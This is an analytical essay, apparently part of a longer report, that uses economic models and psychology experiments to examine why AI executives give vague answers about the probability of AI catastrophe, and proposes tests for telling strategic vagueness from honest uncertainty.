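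Haubrich, who worked at the Cleveland Fed, explained Stein's argument sympathetically but called it "not entirely compelling". One weakness is that the speaker could depart from the agreed categories and announce a slightly lower range. If listeners shift their beliefs slightly in response, small lies become possible again and the arrangement fails. A large, mixed audience makes this problem worse because individual reactions average into a gradual one. Executives speak to millions of people who have not agreed on any categories, so Crawford and Sobel's intervals describe an executive briefing a single regulator better than one answering a reporter.

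Central bankers may also be vague without wanting to mislead anyone. *Reputation for Confidence* (Gáti and Handlan, 2025) models a central bank that wants what is best for the public, but the public misjudges how good its forecasts are. If people think the bank knows more than it does, they will overreact to an exact figure. The bank can safely reveal exactly what it has learned only when its reputation matches its real confidence. Otherwise it chooses a vaguer statement, so that people react by the right amount despite misjudging its forecasts.

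Hassabis's worry about implying false precision is similar. Suppose he estimated the risk at 10% on flimsy evidence. If the public assumed that the head of Google DeepMind must have inside knowledge, they would treat 10% almost as a measurement. If he withheld the number for that reason, his vagueness would be strategic, but he would not be trying to make the risk look smaller.

Instead of staying vague, a speaker could give a number and say it is a guess. Gáti and Handlan argue that a central bank can't do this credibly, because it always benefits if people think it forecasts well. They also argue that people find statements about uncertainty hard to understand. The credibility problem seems smaller for AI, since Hinton calls his own estimates wild guesses without being accused of false modesty.

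The Fed's records are unusually good for testing the theory. Its staff drafted between two and nine alternative statements for each policy meeting from 2005 to 2018. Gáti and Handlan compared these drafts with newspaper coverage and with the frequency of words expressing uncertainty in meeting transcripts. The drafts were more precise when officials sounded more confident, as the model predicts, but the Fed's reputation mattered less than predicted. AI companies don't publish rejected drafts of their executives' answers, so outsiders can't run the same test on them.

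Audiences seem to react more strongly to precise statements. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of Fed announcements from 1994 to 2025, in which Treasury markets reacted more strongly when the Fed's guidance was more precise. A speaker who fears a strong reaction therefore has a reason to be vague, whether or not the reaction would be justified.

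### A public answer can discipline the speaker

Divided audiences don't always make a speaker vague. Wolitzky summarises 1989 work by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons on a speaker who wants one listener to overestimate a quantity and another to underestimate it. The speaker has a reason to lie to either listener in private, but the two incentives can cancel out when the speaker addresses both in public.

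Suppose the executive's losses are squared, as before, and the executive's true estimate is *r*. The executive wants investors to believe *r* − 0.05 and staff to believe *r* + 0.05, but both groups hear the same public answer and come to believe *y*. The total loss is (*y* − *r* + 0.05)² + (*y* − *r* − 0.05)², which simplifies to 2(*y* − *r*)² + 0.005. This is smallest when *y* equals *r*, so the executive does best by telling everyone the true estimate exactly.

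This is the opposite of the result for investors who punish anything above 5% and staff who punish anything below 10%, because the audiences react differently. An honest number is a tolerable compromise if their displeasure grows gradually, but no compromise works if they tolerate everything up to a limit and then walk away. Coxon's accusation that executives sound sensible in the press and fearful in private supports the version with limits, since speakers are more candid in public when the two audiences' gradual pressures cancel out. The support is only slight because he gave no examples.

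### Why silence should give bad news away

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker can lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an approach that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each began in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't falsify it. Under that assumption, refusing to answer should not help the speaker.

Suppose every executive has an estimate between 0 and 30%, with all values equally likely, and could prove it to the public by opening the company's files. All of them want the public to think the risk is low. If they all stayed silent, the public would assume the average, 15%, so anyone with a lower estimate would do better by revealing it. Only executives with estimates from 15% to 30% would then still be silent. The public would take their silence to mean 22.5%, and everyone below that would reveal their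 estimates too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only an executive at exactly 30% had nothing to gain by speaking. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

People do refuse to answer questions, so something must stop the unravelling. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company earns. His explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so they can't tell a manager with bad news from one who doesn't know. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

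Suppose a quarter of executives have no estimate and can't prove that they have none, while the rest have estimates spread evenly from 0 to 30%, as before. There is now a stable outcome in which executives below 20% reveal their estimates and those above 20% keep quiet. The silent executives include the quarter with no estimate, for whom the public would guess 15% if it could identify them. They also include another quarter of all executives, whose estimates lie between 20% and 30% and average 25%. The public can't separate the two groups and assumes 20% for both, so an executive at exactly 20% gains nothing by switching.

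If an executive who privately believes the probability is 29% stays vague, the public assumes 20%. This hurts executives who really have no idea, because the public treats them as if they were hiding something and assumes 20% for them instead of 15%. The public's average belief across all executives is still 15%.

Saying "nobody can know" works by enlarging the group of executives who might have no estimate. If a fraction *p* of executives have none, the cut-off in this example is 30% divided by (1 + √*p*), which is also the probability the public assumes when an executive stays silent.

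| Executives without an estimate | What the public assumes after a refusal |
|---|---|
| none | 30% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 44% | 18% |
| 81% | about 16% |

An executive who persuades the public that hardly anyone could have an estimate can refuse to give one with almost no penalty. Altman's joke about people with an exact figure for doomsday makes this kind of argument, whatever he meant by it, and so does Ibrahim's "just me guessing". Both remarks may be sincere, because the argument equally protects executives who are hiding an estimate and those who have none.

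Altman weakened his own defence by adding that the odds were "very low", which someone with no idea at all couldn't say. Listeners can conclude that he has at least a rough estimate and is withholding it, which puts him closer to the executives who should disclose theirs under the unravelling argument. Smith has the same doubt about applying the theory to company earnings, asking how a firm could know nothing useful about them.

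Jung and Kwon also suggest a way to detect withholding. If investors hear bad news from another source and the manager then releases information showing that things are not as bad as they feared, the manager probably had that information all along. Hubinger's ">10%" was bad news of this sort. An executive with a private estimate of 2% would have had a good reason to announce it that week, but none is known to have done so. Perhaps executives had no estimates, or none lower than Hubinger's. But safety staff might have punished an executive for saying 2%, and lawyers may have wanted everyone to stay quiet before a share sale, so the silence is only weak evidence about what executives believed.

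Executives may also refuse to give an estimate because disclosing it would harm the company, even when everyone knows they have one. In a model by Robert Verrecchia, disclosure harms the company whatever the news is. If revealing any number did as much damage as raising perceived risk by five percentage points, executives with estimates above 20% would again keep quiet, but the public would know that their estimates were all above 20% and would assume 25%. Refusing therefore protects executives less than it does when they might not have an estimate. Smith cites research on managers who refuse to answer questions about monetary amounts, places and times during calls with investors. The researchers attribute these refusals to a wish to protect commercially useful information.

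The model fits p(doom) imperfectly because an executive can't prove a belief. It fits a company's refusal to publish test results or internal forecasts much better. The model also assumes that everyone agrees which news is bad. Safety staff may think worse of an executive who says 0.1% than of one who says 20%, so it is unclear whether listeners should take silence as a sign of a high estimate or a low one.

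Executives may have no estimate because they never had a use for one. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the speaker has to acquire the information before talking, which usually takes effort or money. Someone who plans to say only "not zero" has no reason to spend weeks working out whether the risk is 3% or 12%. When a reporter asks, the executive can honestly say they don't know, even though they chose not to find out.

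### Forecasters who want to look accurate

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who cares only about seeming well informed, whereas the speakers in the models above care what people conclude about the risk. The expert receives private evidence about whether something will happen and makes a report, which an evaluator later compares with the outcome. Honest reporting is usually not the expert's best strategy.

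In the simplest case, the evidence points either to the event or against it, and an expert of average ability has evidence that is right, say, 70% of the time. Suppose everyone initially gives a disaster a 5% chance, and the expert's evidence points to disaster. The expert's probability rises to only about 11%, so the expert predicts that nothing will happen, which has an 89% chance of being right. An expert with reassuring evidence makes the same prediction, so listeners learn nothing from it. With 70% accuracy, experts report honestly only if the initial probability is between 30% and 70%. To report honestly on a 5% event, they would need evidence that is right at least 95% of the time.

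Most forecasters can give a number instead of a yes or no, but they can still have a reason not to report their honest forecast. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) considers forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. Suppose everyone expects 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 6%, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 4%. Clients who expect honesty will infer from 4% that the evidence pointed to 6%, which will make the forecaster look poorly informed if growth turns out to be 3%. The forecaster would rather have them think the evidence pointed to 4%, the most likely outcome, and so announces 3%, the average of 2% and 4%.

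Clients eventually catch on to the distortion, and it stops working. The forecasts are then less precise than honest ones, though not slanted towards the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen note the paradox that people forecast poorly because they want to look like good forecasters. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, supports part of the theory. People reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

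Reputation can also make forecasters exaggerate. When only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, forecasters move away from the consensus, because a lucky guess far from it has fewer rivals. People who know they are well informed may exaggerate too, since those with better evidence tend to hold more extreme views. These motives are hard to separate, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and bias in one framework.

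Most of these models require somebody to check the forecast. Growth forecasts can be checked against each year's figures, but if extinction happens, nobody will be left to penalize an executive who put it at 1%. A forecast of extinction can be scored only if people survive, in which case 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, 10% gets 0.01 and 25% gets 0.0625. An executive who cared only about later scores would therefore say 0%, whatever the evidence. Almost no executive does, so they either care about something else or expect people to judge them sooner.

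People judge a forecast before the outcome is known, using what they already believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention a model by Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak in which investors see what a manager reports but never see the true state. If the question is never settled, agreeing with the audience is the safest way to look well informed, and copying what other executives have said is nearly as safe. Speakers then gain a reputation for being sensible rather than accurate. The part of the theory that still applies predicts bland answers near the audience's existing view, and different answers for different audiences.

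The original theory still applies to smaller events that are expected sooner. An executive who forecasts a major AI-assisted cyberattack within two years will still be in the job when the result is known, and so has a reason to shade or blur the forecast in the way Ottaviani and Sørensen describe.

### Where the models' predictions differ

A phrase like "not zero" is consistent with every model here, so it isn't evidence for one over another. The models differ in when the same executive would become more precise.

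| Source of vagueness | When the speaker should become more precise | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| audiences with conflicting limits | alone with one audience, or once the audiences' limits overlap | the vague phrase is compatible with numbers that each side would accept |
| a biased speaker whom listeners can't check | when interests move closer together or lying becomes costly | reassuring answers are vaguer than alarming ones |
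| a public that misjudges the speaker's confidence | when the evidence improves, or the public learns how weak it is | vagueness even in front of a friendly audience |
| doubt about whether the speaker has an estimate | when others learn that the estimate exists, or rumours are worse than the truth | people who refuse have higher estimates, on average, than those who answer |
| a reputation for accuracy | when opinion is evenly split beforehand | answers cluster near what the audience already believes |

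The executives' statements fit several of the models. Altman's "very low" is both reassuring and vague, as the model of bias predicts, while Amodei's more alarming answers come with numbers. But the model of conflicting limits fits this contrast equally well, because Amodei's staff and investors have had the longest to accept a number. Amodei's September statements fit the model of bias poorly, since they were among his most alarming and contained no probability.

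The main objection to strategic vagueness is that rational listeners should see through it. If they know that executives with frightening estimates say "not zero", they should find the phrase frightening. The examples support this objection. Crawford and Sobel's speaker ends up worse off than if listeners knew the truth, and the silent executives gain only at the expense of the ignorant ones, with no change in the public's average belief. Alesina and Cukierman similarly find that if voters know a party has become keener to win, they allow for it, and the party's extra moderation doesn't improve its chances.

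Vagueness can therefore lower the average perceived risk only if some listeners are naive, for instance because they take "not zero" to mean "nearly zero" without asking why the speaker chose that phrase. Many people watching a ten-second clip may well do this.

An executive whose listeners want different things can benefit from staying vague even if none of them is naive. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 60% chance that the executive privately puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and a 40% chance that the executive puts it at 20%. Investors will sell only if they are more than 50% sure that the estimate is above 5%. Staff will resign only if they are more than 75% sure that it is below 10%. An executive who says 2% loses the staff, and one who says 20% loses the investors, so an executive with either estimate says "not zero". Listeners know that this reveals nothing about which estimate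 the executive holds. Investors therefore remain 40% sure that it is above 5%, staff remain 60% sure that it is below 10%, and neither group leaves.

The executive has not deceived anyone, and benefits only because each group has weaker evidence than it requires to act. If a leaked email made the staff 80% sure of the lower estimate, they would act and the executive would immediately lose this benefit.

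## Whether vagueness protects a speaker's reputation

In the models of strategic vagueness, an executive who says "not zero" loses support only because of what listeners conclude about the risk or the speaker's knowledge. Real listeners may also dislike the vagueness itself. Psychologists and economists have tested whether they do, using forecasts of lava flows and share prices, and games in which players earn money by misleading each other.

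### Speakers like words and listeners like numbers

People generally prefer to hear probabilities as numbers but to state them in words. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, called this the preference paradox, and several other studies have found the same pattern. Since people with nothing to hide also prefer words, Altman's choice of "very low" over a percentage is weak evidence that he was being strategically vague.

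Listeners want an answer to be both informative and correct, but these aims conflict. An estimate of "between 0 and 100%", for example, is always correct but useless. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) examined this conflict in three studies that asked participants to rank estimates by preference. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark) reviews later research that found people trust precise forecasts more than vague ones, although precise forecasts are less likely to contain the true answer.

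Speakers respond to this pressure. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave a narrower answer than they were confident in, even when they could make it as broad as they liked. If they were allowed to answer "don't know", they could avoid choosing between an uninformative answer and an unreliable one. Ibrahim may have been avoiding the same choice when she declined to go beyond "not zero".

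Investors don't always want the most precise forecast. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts* (2011), Du, Budescu and colleagues analysed 11 years of company earnings forecasts and found that firms with less predictable earnings were more likely to give a range. They argue that investors first decide whether a range or a single figure suits the subject, following the congruence principle that a forecast should be about as precise as the evidence allows. When investors want a range, they prefer a narrow one. By this standard, Amodei's 10–25% would appeal more than Shear's 5–50%.

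Words can also convey information that a speaker can't easily put into a number. Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, found that the tone of financial analysts' reports predicted both the errors in the analysts' numerical forecasts and their later revisions. The analysts apparently knew more than their forecasts included. An executive's explanation may likewise be informative even without a percentage.

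### Trust before anyone knows the outcome

Officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this by giving 1,122 people a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some participants saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

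The range did not significantly change trust in the figure, but the sentence reduced that trust by *d* = 0.75, where *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Three more experiments gave broadly similar results. Across all four experiments, with 4,249 participants, the verbal warning lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 and trust in the people behind it by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the figure by only 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in the people behind it. One experiment used immigration statistics, which are politically contested in Britain. Participants who disliked immigration trusted the statistics less but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

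The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a live article about unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure, and the statisticians responsible for it, as much as readers who saw only "3.9%" did.

These results suggest that Amodei loses little trust by giving a range instead of a single number. They are less informative about "not zero", because the verbal warnings in these experiments accompanied a number rather than replacing it. All the figures also described the present or the past. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study of COVID-19 forecasts that is closer to the case of AI. In that study, people who saw an estimate of future deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than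 people who saw a single number.

Listeners seem to mind a hesitant speaker more than an uncertain forecast. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between two advisers. People rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", but they didn't dislike advisers who gave a range, stated a numerical probability or called one outcome "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was an otherwise confident adviser who added "probably".

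Ranges may even make advice more persuasive. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let participants choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies that tested the effect of ranges, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it included a range around the estimate, though the difference was sometimes small enough to be due to chance.

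An executive can therefore be open about uncertainty and still sound competent. "Between 10% and 25%" is a confident statement about an uncertain subject, whereas Ibrahim's "just me guessing" is closer to "not sure". Listeners may think less of her for saying this, even if her phrase more accurately describes what anybody knows.

### Blame when an unlikely event happens

A forecaster's reputation can also change once people learn the outcome. Jenkins and colleagues told 291 people about a volcanologist who had forecast how far lava would flow. Depending on the group, the volcanologist called it "unlikely" that the lava would reach 3.5 kilometres, gave a "20% likelihood", or used both expressions. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres.

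The ratings fell in every group, most for "unlikely" and least for "20% likelihood". The wording accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in how far the ratings fell and 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast had been.

Combining a word with a number only partly protected the speaker's reputation. The volcanologist lost significantly more credibility with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. Putting the number first worked better, and people judged "20% likelihood (unlikely)" to be less wrong than "unlikely".

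In a second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts of a flood or a forest fire, "10–30% likelihood" protected the forecaster's reputation as well as "20% likelihood" did. A third experiment, with 246 people, found no significant difference between 20%, 10–30% and 15–25%.

Before participants knew the outcome, the wording of a forecast had no consistent effect on the forecaster's credibility in any of the three experiments. It also had no overall effect on whether participants would evacuate a city or how much they would pay for insurance. An executive who had called a disaster "unlikely" might therefore lose some respect without customers or investors acting any differently.

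Jenkins and colleagues recommend using numbers for unlikely events wherever possible. But the unlikely event always happened in their experiments, so they didn't test the more common outcome. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested both. In two experiments, 258 people and then another 601 imagined a financial adviser who called a share "unlikely" to rise substantially or gave it "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment). They imagined not buying the share, and then learned whether it had risen or fallen.

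| What the share did | Which wording left the adviser more credible | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose substantially | the number | *d* = 0.96 | *d* = 0.80 |
| fell substantially | "unlikely" | *d* = 0.80 | *d* = 0.46 |

When the adviser instead called a rise "likely", or gave it about a 70% or 75% chance, the choice between words and numbers made no difference.

Collins and Mandel explain this by directionality. "Unlikely" drew attention to the possibility that the share would not rise and sounded like advice not to buy, so the adviser got the credit if the share fell and the blame if it rose. "About a 20% chance" was less clear as advice and brought the adviser less credit or blame. After accounting for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had turned out well, the researchers found almost no relationship between the forecast's numerical accuracy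 and the adviser's credibility.

The second experiment warrants a little caution. Its participants on average took "unlikely" to mean a 48% chance, far above what most studies find, so some of them may not have been reading carefully. The first experiment didn't measure how participants interpreted the word.

These results reverse the practical advice for a speaker who cares only about average credibility. In the second experiment, "unlikely" gained 0.46 if the event didn't happen and lost 0.80 if it did. If we treat the two figures as being on the same scale, the word does better than the number whenever the event's probability is below 0.46 ÷ (0.46 + 0.80), or about 37%. For an event with a 20% chance, the word's average advantage is about 0.2. In the first experiment, the break-even point is higher, at about 45%.

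The calculation is even more one-sided for human extinction, which would leave nobody to blame the speaker. If Altman's "very low" works like "unlikely", his reputation can only gain from it.

A disaster with survivors would be different. Suppose criminals used an AI model to make a pathogen that killed 100,000 people. Altman's "very low" referred only to extinction, but many people would probably remember it as a reassurance about AI in general. An executive who had said "not zero" might fare better. Jenkins and colleagues expected speakers to lose less credibility after an event happened if they had used a phrase that draws attention to it happening, such as "a chance", but had not tested this. By the same logic, an executive who said "not zero" should get less credit if no disaster happens.

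### Vagueness in place of lies

In these experiments, the researchers chose the forecasters' words. In other experiments, economists have let participants choose how vague to be and paid them based on the result.

Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011), in *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, studied pairs of players who could each contribute to a joint project. The leader learned whether the project's value was low, medium or high, then decided whether to contribute and sent the follower a message about the value. The follower saw the leader's choice and message before deciding whether to contribute.

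If the value was high, both players did best by contributing. If it was medium, a player who contributed lost 10 points and the other player gained 60. A selfish follower who knew the value was medium would contribute nothing, even if the leader contributed. The leader therefore had a reason to hide a medium value.

In the experiment reported in Serra-Garcia and colleagues' 2010 working paper, 96 participants, mostly students, played 21 rounds. When the true value was medium, leaders who had to name a single value lied in 72% of cases, usually by claiming it was high. Another group of leaders could also say "medium or high", name other combinations, or send a blank message. False claims of a high value made up about 28% of that group's messages, compared with 63% in the first group, and 40% of its messages were vague. Many people evidently preferred hiding the truth to lying about it, as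 one would expect if lying feels worse than being vague.

But a vague message was a sign that the value was medium, because when it was high leaders usually said so and were vague only 19% of the time. A follower who noticed this would have been less willing to contribute after a vague message. Yet when the value was medium, followers contributed 65% of the time if leaders could be vague, compared with 53% if leaders had to be precise and 60% if they couldn't send messages. These differences could be due to chance.

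Followers may have paid more attention to what the leader did than to what the leader said, since they mostly copied the leader's contribution. The deception was also fairly benign, because each player earned 90 points if both contributed to a medium-value project and 40 if neither did. An executive who plays down a danger to the public doesn't necessarily benefit the public in the same way.

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) created a sharper conflict of interest in an experiment with 158 participants in Munich. A sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and earned more if a receiver guessed a high number, while the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. Senders couldn't lie, but in one version of the game they could give any range that contained the true number, or stay silent.

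Senders quickly learned that the best strategy was to give a range starting at their true number. Someone with a 2 would typically say "2 to 5", which is true but makes the number sound higher. A receiver who thought about the sender's motives would guess 2, and one who took the range at face value would guess the midpoint, 3.5. When the message was vague or missing, receivers' guesses were on average 25% of the way up the range, while the true numbers were 13% of the way up. The researchers classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated, because they hardly ever guessed the midpoint, and the rest as naive.

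An executive who wants a danger to look small would use the same trick in reverse, giving a range from zero to the true estimate. Someone who believed 10% would say "between 0 and 10%". Mann's answer has this form, but someone who honestly couldn't decide between 1% and 10% would also give an answer like that. A listener as suspicious as the sophisticated receivers would take Mann's estimate to be 10%, while most people would probably take it to be nearer 5%.

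In the other version of the game, senders had to give the exact number or say nothing. They gave some information only 51.5% of the time, compared with 75% when they could be vague, but naive receivers made smaller errors because a range could no longer mislead them. Across all receivers, the improvement was too small to rule out chance, unless the researchers left out senders who had played against their own interests. An interviewer who insists on a single number should similarly expect more refusals, though the answers may mislead fewer people.

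Company managers seem to use vagueness in the same way when their own money is at stake. *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* reports that managers' forecasts before insiders sold shares were more precise than usual about good news and less precise about bad news. The pattern reversed before insiders bought shares. Share prices react less to vague forecasts, so a manager who is about to sell gains by being vague about bad news. This evidence comes from real companies, but earnings forecasts are about results due within months, so investors soon find out whether a manager was right.

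### From lava and share prices to a catastrophe

Listeners can learn to distrust vagueness, but usually only if they get feedback. In the Munich experiment, receivers saw the true number after each of the 15 rounds. They became more suspicious over time, and senders adjusted their messages. The public doesn't see an executive's private estimate after each interview. A leaked email or a court case might reveal one, but this probably happens too rarely for most people to learn from it.

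Other experiments have found that people's scepticism also depends partly on whether it would lead to a conclusion they'd like to avoid. Anyone who sees through a reassuring answer about extinction has to accept that they and their children may be in more danger than they thought, which gives them a strong motive to take the answer at face value.

An AI executive also differs from the volcanologist in helping to create the risk. Listeners might trust an executive's 25% estimate completely and still be appalled that the company keeps developing AI. Ratings of knowledge and trustworthiness don't measure that reaction.

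There is little direct evidence about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 about existential risk before and after the event. Since everyone attended the same talk, the survey can't show whether a number would have made the speaker more credible than a phrase. A better test would randomly assign people to see the same executive say "very low", "not zero", "1%" or "between 1% and 10%", and ask how much they trusted the executive. It could then describe an AI disaster that leaves survivors and ask again.

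Until someone runs such a test, the best guess is that vagueness helps an executive in some circumstances and harms them in others. "Very low" should serve an executive well as long as nothing terrible happens, which could easily be longer than their career. A confidently stated range should reduce trust only slightly in the meantime and protect the speaker more after a disaster that people survive. "I don't know" is probably worse for the speaker's reputation than either, even when the speaker really doesn't know.

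Giving reasons may make a number even more credible. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts use numbers for forecasts and well-reasoned arguments for advice, so that listeners don't have to infer the advice from how the forecast is worded. Their experiments didn't compare numbers given with and without reasons, so this benefit is plausible but unmeasured. An AI executive's advice would have to cover what the company itself should do if the estimate is right. That question is harder to answer than how large the risk is, which could explain some of the reluctance to give a number.

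## Telling strategic vagueness from honest uncertainty

An executive who says "I don't know" probably loses more respect than one who gives a confident range, so some executives who say it must be sincere. Ibrahim said that anything more exact than "not zero" would be "just me guessing", and many people with no stake in an AI company think all such estimates are guesses.

### The case for honest uncertainty

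There are no past cases of human extinction by AI to count, which is why Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's.

People who study the question also disagree about whether and how AI could kill everyone. In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. By October 2026 he regarded his earlier arguments as beginner's objections with well-known answers, though he was still too uncertain to recommend any position (*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers 2026). Estimates vary accordingly. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity. Shendruk reports that within nearly every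 group, estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%.

A number can also mislead listeners about what the speaker knows. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, like an epidemiologist's forecast based on earlier outbreaks. People also repeat numbers without their qualifications, and even Shendruk changes Hubinger's deadline to 2030.

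Even an accurate probability might not be very useful. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. A perfect demand forecast could still have left them unprepared for laptops. An executive might likewise think it more useful to discuss how AI could go wrong than how likely that is.

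This is a good defence of refusing to answer, but not of answering "very low". If nobody has the evidence to say 10%, nobody has the evidence to say "very low" either, and the speaker's job gives the phrase just as much authority. Gold wants people in the industry to explain the dangers without giving a number. Altman's answer on Capitol Hill neither explained the dangers nor gave a number. Hinton gave the BBC a figure while admitting that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

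### Ranges of belief and the need to decide

Some philosophers argue that a reasonable person may have no exact probability. Suppose an executive can choose between two bets with the same prize. One pays if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red, and the other pays if AI kills a million people by 2036. An executive whose probability for the disaster was exactly 10% would prefer the urn if it held 11 red balls and the AI bet if it held 9. Most people would hesitate at 9, at 11 and quite possibly at 20. Defenders of imprecise belief think that people hesitate because their probability is a range, such as 5% to 20%, and that the evidence doesn't justify a narrower one.

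The philosopher Adam Elga objected in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that ranges permit bad decisions. Suppose one bet loses £10 if the disaster happens and wins £15 if it doesn't, and another wins £15 if it happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of £5. But someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% may turn down each bet when it is offered, because each has a negative expected value at one end of the range. Defenders of ranges have replied that a sensible person would consider the two bets together.

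That dispute is about whether a range as wide as 10–80% is rational, so it gives little help to someone who can say only "not zero". A person who believed no more than that could hardly learn anything from evidence. Evidence multiplies the odds of an event by some factor, and a reassuring discovery might cut them to a tenth. But if the odds could have been anything above zero before, they could still be anything above zero afterwards.

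Some decisions also require at least a rough idea of the odds. Gowers doesn't know the probability of extinction, but he writes that if he came to believe it was 30% within five years, he couldn't look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Other decisions don't depend on the level of risk. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is true whether they lower it from 30% or from 1%.

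An executive can therefore decide to fund a safety team without having a p(doom). But to decide to build the technology at all, the executive has to judge that the risk is low enough. Altman told Shontell that he would pause or stop AI development if he needed to. He presumably thinks the risk is below the level that would make him stop, even if he has never put a figure on that level.

### Five tests

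A refusal to give a number is weak evidence of strategic vagueness because honestly uncertain people refuse too. Suppose 90% of executives who were hiding an estimate would refuse, and 60% of those with no estimate would too. A listener who first thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of strategic vagueness at only 60% after a refusal. The tests in the table use behaviour that should separate the two groups better.

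| Test | Counts for strategy | Counts for honest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Other uncertain matters | exact about when superintelligence will arrive, vague about catastrophe | similarly vague about both |
| Audience | a lower risk for ministers or investors than for safety staff in the same weeks | the same answer for everyone |
| Timing | softer answers before a funding round, share offering or vote, and franker ones afterwards | answers that change when the evidence about AI changes |
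| Private records | emails or testimony contain a sharper estimate | the same doubts in private |
| Loose bounds | won't rule out even 50% | gives wide limits when asked |

### Precision about other uncertain matters

Altman is fairly willing to put dates on his predictions. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he'd be "very surprised" if models couldn't do things beyond human ability by 2030, as Fortune (2025) reported. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded that October, he said he expected AI to do 85% of the work of running a division of OpenAI within a "small single-digit number of years". Three days before he joked on Capitol Hill about people who can predict the future, Fortune (2026) quoted him saying "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans.

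But he rarely gives percentages for how likely something is. The 30% to 40% he gave *Die Welt* was the share of the economy's tasks that AI might do. In the October 2025 conversation he put "almost no probability mass" on a future in which AI leaves people without meaning in their lives, and "a significant probability" on big changes to the social contract. "Very low" fits this habit. Dates for new models are also easier to estimate, since OpenAI can extrapolate from past models and knows its own plans. His record on this test is therefore only slight evidence that he is being strategically vague.

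Hassabis does less well on this test. In his July 2025 interview with Fridman, he said that a p(doom) number would imply false precision, but he also put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030 at about 50%. Such a system would be unprecedented too, and experts disagree about what would count as one. He could fairly answer that forecasters can extrapolate from past progress in AI, whereas extinction would require several further steps for which there is no data. But that is a reason to give a wider range for extinction, and he gave no range.

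Amodei gives numbers for both catastrophe and job losses, and presents them as rough. He shows no sign of being precise only when it suits him, except that he doesn't define the catastrophe.

### Audience

A fair comparison needs the same question answered for different audiences within a few weeks. Altman's statements from late summer 2026 come closest. Shortly before he addressed a summit of technology ministers, he told a reporter "I don't want to go too doomer here" and that AI had "all gone quite well so far", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). On stage with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists", who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. Less than two weeks later, he wrote the post about how AI progress "could go very badly".

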